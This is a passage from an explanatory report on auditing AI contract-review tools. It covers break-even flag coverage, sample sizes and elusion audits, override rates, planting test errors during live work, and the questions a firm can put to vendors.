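To find the break-even point, let *c* be the share of errors that the tool flags. Lawyers miss 10% of those and 80% of the rest:

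> errors missed = 50 × (0.1*c* + 0.8(1 − *c*)) = 40 − 35*c*

Setting this equal to the 20 errors missed without flags gives *c* = 20/35, or about 57%. For any three catch rates, the break-even coverage is:

> (catch rate without flags − catch rate on unflagged errors) ÷ (catch rate on flagged errors − catch rate on unflagged errors)

The formula suggests that keeping lawyers alert to unflagged text would help more here than perfecting the flags' wording. If lawyers caught 40% of the unflagged errors instead of 20%, the break-even would fall to 40%. If they caught every flagged error instead of 90%, it would fall only to 50%. Keeping lawyers alert to unflagged text may also be harder, because of the "implied truth effect" discussed in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), in which warnings on some text make the rest seem more accurate than it is.

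Lawyers may also have missed the unflagged errors without the tool's flags. Before attributing a low catch rate to the flags, the firm should check how often the group without flags caught the same errors. The example also treats all errors as equal, although a missed liability cap can matter more than many missed notice addresses.

Fifty errors are barely enough to measure coverage. A tool that flags 35 of 50 could have a true coverage anywhere from about 56% to 81%, a range that includes the break-even point. If it flags 140 of 200, the range narrows to 63% to 76%.

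Measuring the overall benefit takes even more data. At 70% coverage, lawyers catch 69% of all errors, compared with 60% without flags. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group needs about 440 opportunities to catch an error, which is 37 lawyers with 12 errors each, and more if a lawyer who misses one error tends to miss others. Few firms can do this. But a small firm can test whether flags make its lawyers careless, because a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 20% on unflagged errors is so large that about 20 opportunities in each group would usually reveal it.

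### Auditing the findings that nobody flagged

Once the tool is in use, the firm no longer knows which findings are wrong. Litigation lawyers have faced a similar problem for years. Each side has to hand over its relevant documents, and often uses software to discard documents that no person will read. To check the software, lawyers draw a random sample of the discarded documents and measure the share that are relevant, which they call "elusion".

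A firm can sample unflagged findings in the same way, using the same bound as for recalibration. If 300 random checks find no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because at a true rate of 1% the chance of finding none is only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. One error in the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

The right sample size depends on the error rate the firm wants to rule out, so it need not be 300. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in litigation on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points.

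A low error rate among unflagged findings doesn't prove that the flags work. In the example, the 900 unflagged findings contain 15 errors at 70% coverage and 25 at 50%. A sample of 300 would contain about five errors in the first case and eight in the second, a difference small enough that chance could easily reverse it. The audit can show that unflagged findings are mostly right, but measuring coverage requires a test with many known errors.

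The litigation review that Cormack and Grossman reanalysed had the same difficulty. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents, of which only 73 were relevant. The AI tool had found 87.7% of those, and the plausible range for its true rate ran from 78% to 94%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately sampling can measure such reviews, and objects to checking only the software and exempting the people. A contract audit should likewise include a sample of the advice that went to clients, because both the tool's errors and the lawyers' misses end up there.

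Williams doubts that litigation sampling carries over to generative AI. Sampling works in litigation because the software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can settle the right answer at a reasonable cost, and the accepted standard is a rate. Generated text is different every time, checking it can take as long as writing it, and a single invented citation may matter more than a low average error rate. The argument holds for a redrafted clause 12, but it is less convincing when a tool answers "does this lease restrict assignment?" for 400 leases, which is close to sorting documents. Firms can sample answers to such questions but should review each piece of proposed wording.

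At the pace of the legal staff in the non-disclosure experiment, 300 checks would take about 18 hours, which the firm could spread over 12 weeks at 25 checks a week. A random sample will contain few of the findings that worry lawyers most. If "no such clause" findings make up a tenth of the total, the sample will include about 30. Even if all 30 are correct, the firm can't rule out a 9% error rate for such findings, so it should sample them separately.

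Lawyers who read some unflagged work also directly catch errors the tool missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks of US food-assistance payments. When staff reviewed only the cases that AI flagged, cutting the AI's detection rate from 100% to 60% reduced the number of jurisdictions that met an error target from 21 to 17. When staff also did ordinary reviews, the same cut reduced the number only from 27 to 25. The simulation used assumed rates, but the reasoning applies to any tool that misses errors.

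### Override rates, time per flag and model updates

An override rate is the share of findings that lawyers change or reject, and it can be calculated from the tool's log without extra work. Williams notes that a high acceptance rate may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. If overrides fall from 8% to 3% over six months, only the audit can show whether the tool improved or the lawyers began checking less carefully.

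The rate is still useful as an alarm. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a system for hospitals that tracks changes in an AI's outputs and in how often doctors agree with it, without needing to know the correct answers. A contract team could track the share of contracts in which the tool reports no assignment clause. If that share jumps from 5% to 20% in a week, either the firm has received unusual contracts or the tool has changed.

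The time lawyers spend on each flag is another clue to whether they read it. Nobody can read clause 12, compare three meanings of "the preceding year" and decide what to do in four seconds, so if most flags close that fast, lawyers are dismissing them unread. The firm shouldn't make this a target for individuals, because a lawyer can meet it by leaving the window open without reading the flag.

When the vendor updates the model, the firm should run the old and new versions on the same private test set before switching and compare the results finding by finding. A new version that fixes 30 errors and introduces 25 makes fewer errors overall, but the lawyers have no experience with the 25 new ones. The firm needs to repeat the test with lawyers only if the flags look different or cover noticeably more or fewer of the errors.

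Williams observes that an unchanged tool can start giving outdated answers when the law changes, and that results from clean text don't apply to a 500-page scanned record.

### Planting errors in live work

Airports test their security staff during real shifts. Software projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags, and the screeners find out straight away whether they spotted them. At many airports, screeners whose hit rate falls too low have to retrain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at the airport studied caught 88% of the planted threats. A law firm could plant wrong findings in its tool's reports in the same way and measure every month what share its lawyers catch.

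A planted error might reach a client. Airport software limits the equivalent risk. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe a message that appears if the screener doesn't spot the projected threat image within a set time. A contract tool could block the export of a report until it had revealed and removed every planted error, but a lawyer could still read a false finding to the client over the phone before then. Clients may also object to paying for time spent on false findings, and lawyers may resent being deliberately misled.

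Planted errors can also look fake. Screeners judged that 34% of the airport's planted images had visual flaws or showed unrealistic scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. For images projected onto loose items in a tray, the figure was 65%. If lawyers learn to spot planted errors, the catch rate measures only that skill. Reusing errors the tool made on earlier contracts should make the planted ones more realistic.

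People may also get better only at finding the kinds of error the firm plants. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for two rare letters among similar shapes and added trials that mostly contained one of the two. In one experiment, detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a change that could have been chance. Contracts are very different from letters on a screen, but a firm that plants only wrong clause numbers shouldn't expect its lawyers to notice more missing schedules.

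The best argument for planting errors is that it gives lawyers feedback they would otherwise never get. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who resisted an assistant's false claims trusted it just as much later, unless someone confirmed that it had been wrong. Noticing an error doesn't seem to be enough to make people wary of the system that made it.

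Most firms can get that feedback without touching live work by putting finished contracts with known errors into the ordinary review queue. They can agree to this with their lawyers in advance, absorb the cost and reveal the errors the same day. Lawyers may recognise an old deal, which makes the test less realistic, but no client can receive a planted mistake. Planting errors in live work is worth considering only for bulk reviews, where software controls the release of the results and nobody acts on a single report.

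### What vendors report and what buyers should ask

Comparing a tool with a lawyer is useful, but it can't show how well a lawyer does with the tool, and most published results don't measure that. Vals AI's first legal benchmark, covered in Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), compared tools with a lawyer baseline. LexisNexis withdrew from it, citing timing. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports a follow-up on legal research in which four AI products scored within four points of each other.

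Vendors' own figures are even less relevant to how well a lawyer and a tool work together. In Artificial Lawyer's *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don’t* (2026), the contract review company LegalOn reports that its product ranked first on all 21 types of provision, 87 points ahead of the next model on a chess-style rating. According to LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026*, a language model made the comparisons by picking the better of two reviews without knowing who had produced them. A product can win most of these comparisons and still leave half of its errors unflagged. Thomson Reuters (2026) emphasises that experienced lawyers judged its system's work complete, accurate and usable. That is closer to practice, but a lawyer who overlooks an error will also judge the work accurate.

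Recent model reports also leave out calibration, which would be easy to add. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that measuring it requires only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, and that most benchmarks already provide both. They want leaderboards to give calibration its own column, and a buyer can ask a vendor to report it too.

Buyers should also be wary of procedures offered in place of results. Williams found that New York's courts and bar associations kept asking for error rates that nobody had, and relied on training, checklists and human review instead. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, the law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of the firm's lawyers filed invented material anyway. Buyers who are told that a lawyer reviews every finding still need to know how many errors that lawyer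 catches.

| Question for the vendor | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| Which planted problems does the tool miss, and how often does it flag clear clauses? | Counts for each kind of problem, with the number of contracts |
| What share of its errors have a flag? | A percentage, with the number of errors behind it |
| How accurate are the unflagged findings? | Results from a random sample that lawyers checked without seeing the tool's answers |
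| What does its confidence score mean? | Calibration and discrimination on contracts, by type of clause |
| How often does it decline when the answer is there, and answer when it isn't? | Both rates, at the settings the buyer will use |
| What do lawyers catch with and without the flags? | Both catch rates, with the lawyers' experience, the time limit and the tool's error rate |
| Which version did you test, and on what? | The date, contract types, lengths and governing law, and whether scans were included |
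| What happens when the model changes? | Advance notice and time to run both versions |
| Can we run our own test? | Yes, on confidential contracts, with a full export of findings, flags and logs |

Few vendors will have all of these answers in late 2026, and figures on lawyers' catch rates will be the rarest. A buyer who has to choose should insist on the last two rows, because the firm can use them to produce most of the other figures itself.
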